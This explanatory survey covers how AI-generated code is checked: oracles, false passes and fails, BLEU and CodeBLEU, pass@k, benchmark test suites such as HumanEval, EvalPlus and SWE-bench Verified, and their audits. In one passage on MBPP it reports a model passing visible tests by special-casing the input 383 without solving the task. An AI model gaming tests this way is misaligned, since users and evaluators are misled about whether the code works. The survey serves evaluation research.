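# How generated code is checked: tests, rubric judging and runtime verification, and what each can detect

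## What it takes to decide that generated software is correct

Generated code is software that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, writes in response to a request. A person or a program then has to decide whether the code does what was requested. Developers want to know this before they rely on the code, and researchers want to know it so they can compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The decision is also used in training, where a model is rewarded when its code passes the check and so becomes more likely to write whatever the check accepts.

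Methods for checking generated software have changed along with the software. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes early benchmarks that compared a program's outputs with stored answers, later ones in which a language model scored the work against a list of criteria, and recent ones in which an AI agent operates the live program. All of these methods have problems that software testers were writing about decades before any model wrote code.

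### Specification, program and checker

The *specification* is a statement of what the software must do, usually in ordinary language. The *checker* is the set of tests, language model, agent or person that decides whether a program passes. A checker can accept a program that violates the specification or reject one that meets it, and much of the trouble with generated code starts with these errors. Specification and checker are easy to confuse because a programmer who has only the tests will treat them as the specification.

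*OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a tool that looks for weak checks, gives a simple example. The function `getMax` is supposed to return the larger of two whole numbers. The checker requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs, which sounds right. The researchers then introduce a fault that made the program flip the sign of the first number before returning it whenever that number is the larger.

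| Inputs | Right answer | Faulty program returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 5 | 5 | pass |
| 5, 3 | 5 | −5 | fail |
| −1, −110 | −1 | 1 | pass |

The third verdict is wrong because 1, though no smaller than −1 or −110, is neither of them. A tester who ran only the first and third pairs would accept the program. This would be a *false pass*, meaning that the checker accepts a wrong program.

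A tester can just as easily make the check too strict, for example by also requiring the result to be strictly greater than at least one input. The correct `getMax` then fails on the pair 5, 5. This is a *false fail*, in which the checker rejects a correct program. The proper fix is to keep the original check and also require the result to equal one of the two inputs.

Papers rarely use those words, and the terms they do use have conflicting meanings. For Jahangirova and colleagues, a "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive is an alarm about correct behaviour. Work on code generation tends to treat a pass as the positive. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that writes tests for programming-competition problems, measures precision as the share of accepted programs that are correct, so a false positive is a wrong program that was accepted. *From Dead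 Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on coding agents that revive old software, follows the same convention. Other works, including *Veritas* (2026), on checkers that AI agents write, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, avoid the conflict by using plainer words.

| Source | Term for a false pass | Term for a false fail |
|---|---|---|
| Jahangirova and colleagues | false negative | false positive |
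| *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* | false positive | false negative |
| *Veritas* | false acceptance | false rejection |
| *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* | miss | false alarm |

Whether a checker more often rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work depends on who built it. The audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* found 28 defects in the benchmark's own checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work, and in all but one case the builders had at first blamed the model. *Veritas* reports that agent-written checkers also tended to reject correct work on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. When a missing verdict is counted as an error, these checkers accepted only 30% to 52% of the correct solutions, and they rejected a submission that did nothing on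 64% to 100% of the tasks. The same paper finds that false passes are the bigger problem for the benchmark's official checkers.

### The oracle problem

Running a program shows what it does, but not what it should do. Testers call the part of a checker that supplies the intended behavior the *oracle*, and the difficulty of obtaining one is known as the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys this problem.

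Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function D that takes the record of a test, meaning its inputs and outputs, and returns true or false. They compare D with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except for trivial programs. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a) for every test a, and *complete* if G(a) implies D(a). On the runs it judges, a sound oracle therefore never passes wrong behaviour, and a complete one never fails correct behaviour. The first `getMax` check is complete but unsound, and the tightened one is neither sound nor complete.

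The cleanest source for an oracle is a formal specification, written in a mathematical language that a tool can use to decide whether the output is correct. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 dealt with oracles from formal specifications and only 56 with cases where there is no automatic oracle. Generated software mostly starts from a few paragraphs of English, so it usually lacks the kind of specification that this research has studied most.

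*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) considers an extreme case of this problem, in which people write a program because they don't have the answer, so nobody can tell whether its output is right. Davis and Weyuker introduced one workaround, the *pseudo-oracle*, which is a second program that another team writes independently for the same job. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Another workaround is to check a relation that must hold between different runs of one program. For example, `getMax` must return the same result for 5, 3 as for 3, 5. The faulty version returns −5 and 5, which shows that it is wrong even if nobody has worked out the right answer. Some faults, such as crashes, can be detected with hardly any specification. When no other oracle is available, a person has to judge the output.

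Agreement between programs is evidence that they are correct, but not proof, since two teams can misread a request in the same way. Agreement can also be evidence against the oracle, the benchmark's official answer. When several separately generated programs agree with each other but not with the oracle, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* advises benchmark builders to investigate the benchmark.

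### What a finite number of runs can establish

Even a perfect oracle can check only the runs that take place, while correctness is a claim about every input. One bad run is therefore enough to show that a program is incorrect, but good runs prove it correct only if they cover every possibility.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered how long it would take to test every input to a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, which at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Exhaustive testing is still impractical for many programs on faster hardware. With 32-bit integers, `getMax` has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion runs a second. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence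 of bugs but not the absence* points out that this rule has exceptions, because a tester can try every possible input if there are few enough.

The more components a program has, the less likely it is to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. A program with 100 components, each 99% likely to be correct, therefore has about a 37% chance of being correct.

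Inputs that reveal a fault are also hard to find by chance. He et al. give the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive solution walks each path separately, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the naive solution looks fast on them. It runs out of time on a tree that is one long chain, but someone has to think of testing that case.

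*Code coverage* is the share of the program's code that the tests execute, and *specification coverage* is the share of the specified behaviour that they exercise. A program that lacks half of what the user asked for can still have 100% code coverage, because a missing feature has no lines to execute. Neither figure measures how well the oracle detects wrong output. For example, the input pairs 3, 5 and −1, −110 together execute every working line of the faulty `getMax`, yet the weak check passes both.

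In a machine-checked proof, a verifier uses logic to confirm that the code meets a formal specification for every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs it runs. The proof does not show that the specification matches what the person wanted.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the gap with sorting. If the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competition problems with formal specifications, gives a real example. The original specification for one problem, whose answer consists of positions in a list, did not require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it admitted answers such as [−9, −8]. The builders caught this by running their specifications against deliberately wrong outputs.

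When a model writes a specification, it most often goes wrong by covering only part of the required behaviour. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write formal specifications for 500 issues from real software projects. Averaged over three verification tools, 56% passed an audit, and this kind of omission was the most common fault. The auditors were also language models, so the figure is an estimate. An agent that wrote its own specification resolved no more issues than an unaided one, but supplying a correct specification from outside raised the rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. *SWE-Proof* also swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete" used in Barr's survey. It calls a specification sound if the intended behaviour satisfies it and complete if no buggy program can.

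### What each kind of checker observes

A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with stored answers, which serve as the oracle. Benchmarks usually use *hidden tests*, which the model cannot see while it writes the program. The stored answers commonly come from a *reference solution*, a human-written program that the benchmark treats as correct. He et al. use up to eight human-written solutions per problem and rely on their answers when two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, so the solutions act as a pseudo-oracle. The method of comparison also matters, because comparing outputs as plain text would not work for 25.4% of their problems, for instance when the answer is a set whose elements may appear in any order. Benchmarks often report the outcome as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes.

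An LLM judge reads the specification and the source code and returns a verdict or a score, so nobody has to prepare expected outputs. Its oracle is the model's own interpretation of the specification, which researchers may pin down with a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. Barr's survey calls this kind of checker a probabilistic oracle, one that returns a number between 0 and 1. If the judge is right well over half the time on a given case, repeated sampling can make the verdict as reliable as needed. But on cases where it misreads the specification more often than not, a majority vote reinforces the error. There is also some evidence that reading the request biases the judgement. Amster and colleagues, working on formal specifications rather than programs, had one model describe a specification in plain English without seeing the request, and a second compare the description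 with the request. Recall was 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than with a single model that saw both the specification and the request, averaged over faithful and unfaithful specifications.

An agent can check a program by operating it, often through the screen as a GUI agent, and observing what happens. The oracle is again a model's understanding of the specification, but the evidence is what the program did rather than what the code suggests it would do. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) address faults such as a game that compiles and then freezes between scenes. They collected 412 requirements for games, such as that Mario must defeat an enemy by jumping on it, and had judges label each one working or broken. The judge was 77.0% accurate with the code alone and 81.6% accurate with a record of an agent playing the game. The gain is real but hard to interpret from accuracy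 alone, because 323 of the requirements were broken. A checker that always answered "broken" would be right on 78% of the requirements, and all its errors would be false fails. The limits of finite testing also apply to agents. Jia and colleagues note that a pass from their own system means only that no check it ran exposed a violation.

For generated software, *runtime verification* means this last kind of checking, by operating the program. The phrase has an older meaning in formal methods, the mathematical study of program correctness. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes how a tool turns a formal property into a monitor, which checks the trace of an execution, the record of what the system did, against that property. The property might be that no payment leaves an account before the owner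 has logged in. Such a monitor has a precise oracle, but it covers only the executions it observes, and typically only the beginning of a computation that may never end. An agent checking a generated game, by contrast, chooses its own actions and usually has only an English description to judge the results by.

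## Input-output tests for short programs, from 2021 on

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, without running it. They usually used BLEU, a score introduced in 2002 for judging machine translation, which gives identical text 100. BLEU counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or symbols) also appear in the reference, and it lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

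### Why similar text is weak evidence

A single wrong word can break a program but barely change its BLEU score. In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) give the example of a function that should compute the mean of an array. The candidate returns the wrong variable but otherwise matches the reference, and it scores 95.47. Renaming a variable throughout a program lowers its score without changing its behavior.

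Ren and colleagues proposed a score better suited to code, which adds up four weighted parts:

CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df

The second part is a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to keywords such as `int` and `return`. The third ignores names and compares the two programs' syntax trees, which show how their statements and expressions nest. The fourth compares data flow, meaning which variable each value comes from. The faulty mean function scores a perfect 100 for syntax, and only the data-flow part detects that the returned value comes from the wrong place. If all four parts have equal weight, a data-flow mismatch can lower the total by at most 25 points.

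CodeBLEU tracked programmers' ratings slightly better than BLEU did. For writing code from a description, its correlation with the ratings was 0.977, against 0.967 for BLEU. But each coefficient was calculated from the average scores of only four systems, so it is weak evidence that any one high-scoring program works. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) examined individual programs. It sampled 100 programs generated with the prompt that had the best CodeBLEU score, and only 31 behaved like the reference. For translation from C# to Java, the count was 59.

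BLEU scores could also rank models in the wrong order. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) compared a small GPT-2 model with the much larger GPT-Neo on interview-level problems in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. GPT-2 had the higher BLEU score, 29.7 to 29.1, but GPT-Neo's programs passed more of the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs for the same task in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and found that the two overlapped heavily.

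Running the code avoids this problem, but Ren and colleagues objected that execution needs a separate set-up for each programming language, along with compilers and computing power. The 2021 benchmarks run the code despite these requirements.

### APPS, HumanEval and MBPP

Three benchmarks appeared within four months. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the problems in APPS from coding websites. Chen and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's Codex model, wrote the problems in HumanEval by hand because Codex was trained mainly on data from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*.

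| | APPS | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10,000 | 164 | 974 |
| Average tests per problem | 21.2 (test half) | 7.7 | 3 |
| What the model receives | a problem statement, 293 words on average | a function's first line and a description of it | usually one sentence, plus the tests |
| What it must write | a function or a whole program | the body of the function | a short function |

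For a function, the checker calls it with chosen arguments and compares the returned value with the stored answer. For a whole program, it supplies text as input and compares the printed output with the stored answer. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, a measure that Hendrycks and colleagues call strict accuracy. They also reported the average share of tests passed, because strict accuracy was so low in 2021. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed an average of 14.7% of the tests but solved only 3.9% of the problems. The share of tests passed is generous, since a program that always prints "NO" earns partial credit on any yes-or-no problem.

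Generated programs can damage the machine they run on, so Chen and colleagues ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox was built on gVisor, which imitates the host computer's resources so that the program never touches the real ones. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

Models can see MBPP's tests, and this occasionally let one pass without solving the problem. One task is to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on). Of the three numbers in the tests, only 383 is a Woodall number, and the model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues considered such cases rare. With all three tests in the prompt instead of one, the model solved only three more problems, which suggests that it made little use of the tests.

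### How to estimate pass@k

A model can write a different program each time it attempts a problem, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. Generating k programs for each problem and counting the problems with at least one pass gives an estimate of pass@k that varies a lot between runs.

Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger pool of n programs and count the number c that pass. They then calculate how often a random choice of k programs from the pool would include a pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs out of n. A choice contains no passing program only if all k come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n−c, k) ways. Therefore

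pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems. With 10 programs, 3 passes and k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 choices without a pass among C(10, 5) = 252, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice includes a pass and the estimate is 1.

One shortcut is to compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k from the observed pass rate c/n, which gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832 in the example. This amounts to returning each program to the pool before drawing the next, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

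The first formula is right on average, but the shortcut tends to underestimate pass@k. Suppose that each program passes independently with probability p, so the true pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. Any k different programs from the pool all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The first formula averages over all such choices, so its expected value is the true pass@k. The shortcut raises an estimated failure rate to the power k. Because the average of a power is at least as large as the power of the average, this overstates the chance that all k programs fail. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The gap shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory using the shortcut could appear to have a better model merely by generating more samples.

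For large n the binomial coefficients become too big to compute directly. An equivalent form multiplies together the terms (1 − k/i) for every i from n−c+1 to n and subtracts the result from 1. In the example this is 1 − (3/8)(4/9)(5/10), which is again 0.917.

When k is above 1, pass@k assumes that somebody can pick out the program that works. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, but a programmer with no tests cannot tell which of the 100 to keep. Codex-S, a further-trained version, solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to select a program, and 44.5% when they selected the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability. Extra attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass a weak test suite.

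### How many accepted programs were wrong

Austin and colleagues noticed that MBPP's tests were too easy to pass. One task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No string in the tests contains that character more than twice, so deleting every occurrence also passes, and every solution the model produced did this. The researchers then wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model solved 33 of them under the original tests but 29 under the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were false passes.

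Hendrycks and colleagues checked the APPS problems that had the fewest tests. GPT-Neo had passed 12 problems with two tests each, but 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. The paper reports a false-positive rate below 1% because it divides the 8 by all 886 wrong programs that the model wrote for such problems. That rate measures how often two tests let a wrong program through. Someone reading a benchmark score, however, needs to know how many of the accepted programs work, which here was 4 out of 12. GPT-Neo wrote so few correct programs that even a low false-positive rate produced more false passes than true ones.

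The widest early comparison is in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming competitions. For each dataset, including DeepMind's own CodeContests, the researchers took 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
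|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

Each row is based on 50 programs, so these figures are rough. The margin of error on HumanEval's 30% is about 13 percentage points either way. The number of attempts per problem also differs, from 200 for HumanEval to 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. Fewer attempts tend to produce fewer false passes, so the comparison, if anything, favours HumanEval and APPS. The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. APPS had almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet twice the share of false passes. The researchers point out that an average can hide problems with very few tests, and that many tests may cover similar cases.

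They enlarged the suites by randomly altering existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 produced the same output, which became the expected answer. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests or whose tests all had the same answer, which accounts for part of the fall from 62% to 4%.

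Competition problems include a time limit in their specification. When programs that exceed it are also counted as wrong, as in the last column, 46% of the accepted programs were still false passes. Exposing a slow program usually takes a large input, but the researchers took their tests from the Codeforces website, which cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters. Speed has remained hard to test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a re-run of 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of program efficiency. Under the supplied tests, only 6.11% of the solutions that the benchmarks presented as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions.

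### EvalPlus and the faults in HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, enlarged HumanEval's suite from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764. Their system, EvalPlus, shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and asks for new inputs that would be hard to handle. This yields about 30 starting inputs, or seeds, per problem. Asking ChatGPT for hundreds more would be slow and expensive, so an ordinary program alters the seeds according to their type. It changes a number by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and inserts, deletes or changes items in a list. EvalPlus keeps each valid new input and can alter it again.

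Some of the altered inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for the task. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers wrote explicit conditions that an input must meet, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate them. It then runs the reference solution and the model's program on each remaining input and compares the outputs.

One HumanEval problem is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorts them and then converts the result to a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out in order on HumanEval's inputs, but they come out unsorted when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

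Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4 went from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that 20 of the 145 programs that had passed were wrong. ChatGPT went from 73.2% to 63.4%. The largest relative drop was 19.3% for a single sampled attempt and 28.9% for pass@100, consistent with more attempts letting more wrong programs through. About 14% of GPT-4's passes were false, well below the 30% in the AlphaCode study, but that study used a much weaker model and gave it 200 attempts.

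The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original suite but beat it on the new one. WizardCoder-CodeLlama led by 64.6% to 63.4%, or two problems out of 164, which is too small a difference to show which model is better.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote all of the reference solutions and compared the new versions with the originals. They found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten were errors of logic, five were failures on special cases such as an empty list, and three were solutions that ran too slowly. One faulty reference is supposed to recognise valid dates and contains this check for the shorter months:

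`if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False`

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition `day > 30` applies to every month, and the function rejects 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's test inputs exposed this bug. If the researchers had generated new inputs but used the old reference solution to produce the expected outputs, every correct program would have failed on that date.

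Vague descriptions can also make correct code fail. Austin and colleagues revised part of MBPP by hand, adding missing details to the descriptions and correcting tests that, for instance, required two decimal numbers to be exactly equal. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their largest model's solve rate rose from 63% to 79%. Some of that gain came from the model writing better code when the descriptions were clearer, so it doesn't directly measure how many correct programs the original tests rejected.

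### What coverage and the number of tests can show

Programmers commonly judge a test suite by its *line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is stricter and requires the tests to make each decision in the program go both ways. Tests can meet both standards and still miss a fault, as the date function shows. The date 31 April makes the faulty condition true and 5 April makes it false, and the function answers correctly both times. The fault appears only on the 31st of a month with 31 days, and a tester can't learn from coverage that such a date needs testing.

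*Mutation testing* instead measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program that is assumed to be correct and introduces one small error into each, for example by changing `<` to `≤`. These altered copies are called *mutants*, and a test "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it. The share of mutants killed measures the suite's strength. If a tool removed the brackets from a corrected version of the date function, the mutant would survive until somebody added a test such as 31 December. Some mutants cannot be killed because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, if a `getMax` function returns the first number when it is greater than the second, and otherwise returns the second, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" does not change the result.

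Liu and colleagues compared these measures by shrinking their large suite. Each smaller suite kept HumanEval's original tests and added just enough others to match the full suite on one measure. GPT-4's scores show how many of its 20 wrong programs each suite accepted.

| Test suite | Average tests | GPT-4's score | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 20 |
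| Same branch coverage as the full suite | 11.3 | 86.0% | 16 |
| Kills the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 11 |
| Catches the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% | 4 |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0% | 3 |
| Full EvalPlus suite | 764 | 76.2% | 0 |

The last zero is true by definition, since the full suite was used to identify the 20. Mutants were a better basis for selecting tests than branch coverage, but other models' real mistakes were the best, probably because misreading a task produces different errors from changing a symbol in the code. Those mistakes came from models available in 2023, so a suite selected with them may do less well against a model that fails differently.

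The number of tests needed to detect a fault depends on how many inputs the fault affects. If it affects a fraction q of all inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently at random, each test misses it with probability 1 − q, and all n tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, 8 tests miss it 92% of the time and 600 tests miss it 0.2% of the time. For a fault that affects one input in a thousand, 600 tests still miss it 55% of the time.

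The formula assumes that each input is drawn independently, but EvalPlus produces its hundreds of inputs by altering about 30 seeds. The altered copies resemble the seeds, so if no seed comes close to triggering a fault, most of the copies will miss it too. Thirty independent tests would miss a fault that 1% of inputs trigger 74% of the time. The real miss rate for EvalPlus could be higher or lower than any of these figures, because ChatGPT chose the seeds for difficulty and not at random. The value of q also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. For the slow tree program that He and colleagues describe, random drawing makes q almost zero.

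### Tests written by language models

The early benchmarks are now much less useful for comparing leading models. *Beyond Passing Tests* includes HumanEval+ (EvalPlus's enlarged version), MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench v6 (a later set of competition problems) only to connect its results to earlier work. Tests for short programs are still needed for training, but competition websites publish many more problems than test suites. Since 2025, several groups have had language models write the missing tests.

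The safer design has the model produce only the inputs and takes the answers from human solutions, as EvalPlus does. Researchers can then validate the suite on programs whose correctness they already know. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark drawn from major programming competitions, defines the two rates involved:

- true positive rate = correct solutions that pass ÷ all correct solutions
- true negative rate = incorrect solutions that fail ÷ all incorrect solutions

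False fails lower the share of correct solutions that a set of tests accepts, and false passes lower the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. AetherCode combined generated tests with work by experts and reached 100% on both measures for the solutions it had collected. Its tests could still miss a mistake that none of those solutions contains.

*CodeContests+* (2025) replaced the AlphaCode dataset's tests with ones written by an LLM agent and checked both suites against the known verdicts on 1.72 million submissions. The new tests were more accurate, most clearly in their true positive rate, so the older suite had been rejecting many correct programs. AlphaCode's manual check could not detect this because it covered only accepted programs. Models trained with the new tests also improved more.

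Known verdicts are sometimes hard to get. One website no longer publishes its official tests, so He and colleagues used a partial archive of them, which gave 653 problems. *AutoCode* (2025) compares its generated tests with official judgments on 7,538 problems from existing datasets, which had already filtered out some that are hard to test. It adds 720 recent, unfiltered problems, including interactive ones, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. The earlier methods could not be run on this harder set because their code was not public.

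Finding an input that makes a particular wrong program fail is harder than producing plausible inputs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) tested 19 models on the harder task, using 500 recent problems and 100,000 human solutions. Qwen3-32B, one of the best, scored 43.8%, compared with 93.3% for human experts. Much stronger models have appeared since those tested, which date from mid-2025, so the size of the gap is out of date.

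When the model also writes the expected answers, false fails become the main problem. A correct program passes only if every expected answer in the suite is right. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests will accept a correct program only 36% of the time. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that model-written suites accepted between 4% and 44% of correct solutions. About 70% of the suites ran without trouble but required some incorrect behaviour.

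The same suites rejected 94% to 98% of incorrect solutions. That rate alone does not show that the suites are good because, according to the paper, a suite that rejects nearly every program will also reject nearly every incorrect one. The paper's remedy is to run each suite on known correct solutions first. This reduced the false-fail rate from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, and the remaining suites still rejected at least 83% of incorrect solutions.

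Both kinds of error can occur on a single task. *QTestBench* (2026), on code for quantum computers, describes a task in which the program must build a small circuit and return a number. One generated test suite never ran the program on the official inputs, so programs that returned wrong values passed every test. Another suite compared the results, but with a numerical tolerance so narrow that it rejected the human reference solution.

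A developer who wants tests for new code usually has no solution known to be correct. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) uses the nearest substitute, the code itself. Four models wrote tests for 895 functions under four prompting strategies, giving 14,320 results, of which 72.1% were usable. In 623 cases, the test ran but expected something other than what the function returned. Coverage tools do not reveal such errors, because they may count the lines that ran before the comparison failed.

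Existing code that is treated as correct may contain the bug that the tests should find. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) studies tests that a model writes after reading a faulty function. Some of these tests encode the fault as the expected behaviour, so they pass on the faulty version and fail once somebody fixes it. A test like this would have looked correct in the count of 623. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, therefore recommends checking expected outputs against the specification or with the developers, and running generated suites on programs with known faults.

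## Tests taken from real projects, and the correct work they reject

Each task in HumanEval and similar benchmarks is to write one short program. Most programming work involves changing a large existing code base, and benchmarks for this kind of work usually take their tasks and tests from open-source projects. Developers wrote those tests to check their own specific changes, so the tests often reject correct solutions written by others.

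### How an issue becomes a task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs and request features in messages called *issues*. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a *pull request*, which contains the proposed changes and usually some new tests. The project's maintainers discuss it and may merge it into the code. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, turned 2,294 resolved issues from 12 Python projects into tasks, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

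The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It has to produce a *patch*, a set of changes to the existing code. The benchmark then runs two groups of hidden tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests come from the pull request. They fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own patch is in place, so they should show whether a patch resolves the issue.
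- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' patch. They show whether the agent has broken something that used to work.

The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both groups. A program can sort the tests by running them before and after applying the developers' patch, so nobody has to write an oracle. But this procedure guarantees only that the tests accept the developers' patch.

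Some issues describe what their tests check, but others don't. One SymPy issue reports that the algebra library's function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test checks that it now handles this text. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires the function to warn that the setting "is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", in the exact words the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. The agent can't see that discussion, and it fails the test if it makes `copy` work instead.

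*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, says a benchmark can fairly hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the specification requires support for all valid files in JSON, a common data format, a hidden test can use any valid JSON file. It can't require support for YAML, a different format that the specification doesn't mention.

### The selection of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. They reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to exclude a problem. By this standard, 38.3% of the problems had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. In all, the review excluded 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI chose 500 of the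 rest, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contains more easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible ones.

Excluding a problem after one objection probably removed many sound ones. Flawed problems could still remain if none of the three reviewers noticed the flaw, and a reviewer has to imagine the correct solutions that a test might reject. As models improved, they began to write such solutions.

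### The audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

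| Finding | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

The problem pylint-4551 belongs to the first row and concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

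The developers' patch adds a helper function called `get_annotation`. The name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file begins by importing the function. If the agent gave its own helper a different name or didn't write one, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the patch fails even if it produces correct diagrams.

In sympy-18199, from the second row, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` should find every x for which x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, a is 17·17 = 289, n is 5 and p is 17. Both 289 and 0^5 leave a remainder of 0, so 0 belongs in the answer. To fix this, an agent only needs to check whether p divides a and, if so, include 0.

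However, the pull request resolved three issues, and one of its changes made the function work when p is not a prime number. The benchmark's description mentions only the missing zero, but its tests cover all three issues. Models often fixed the missing zero and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

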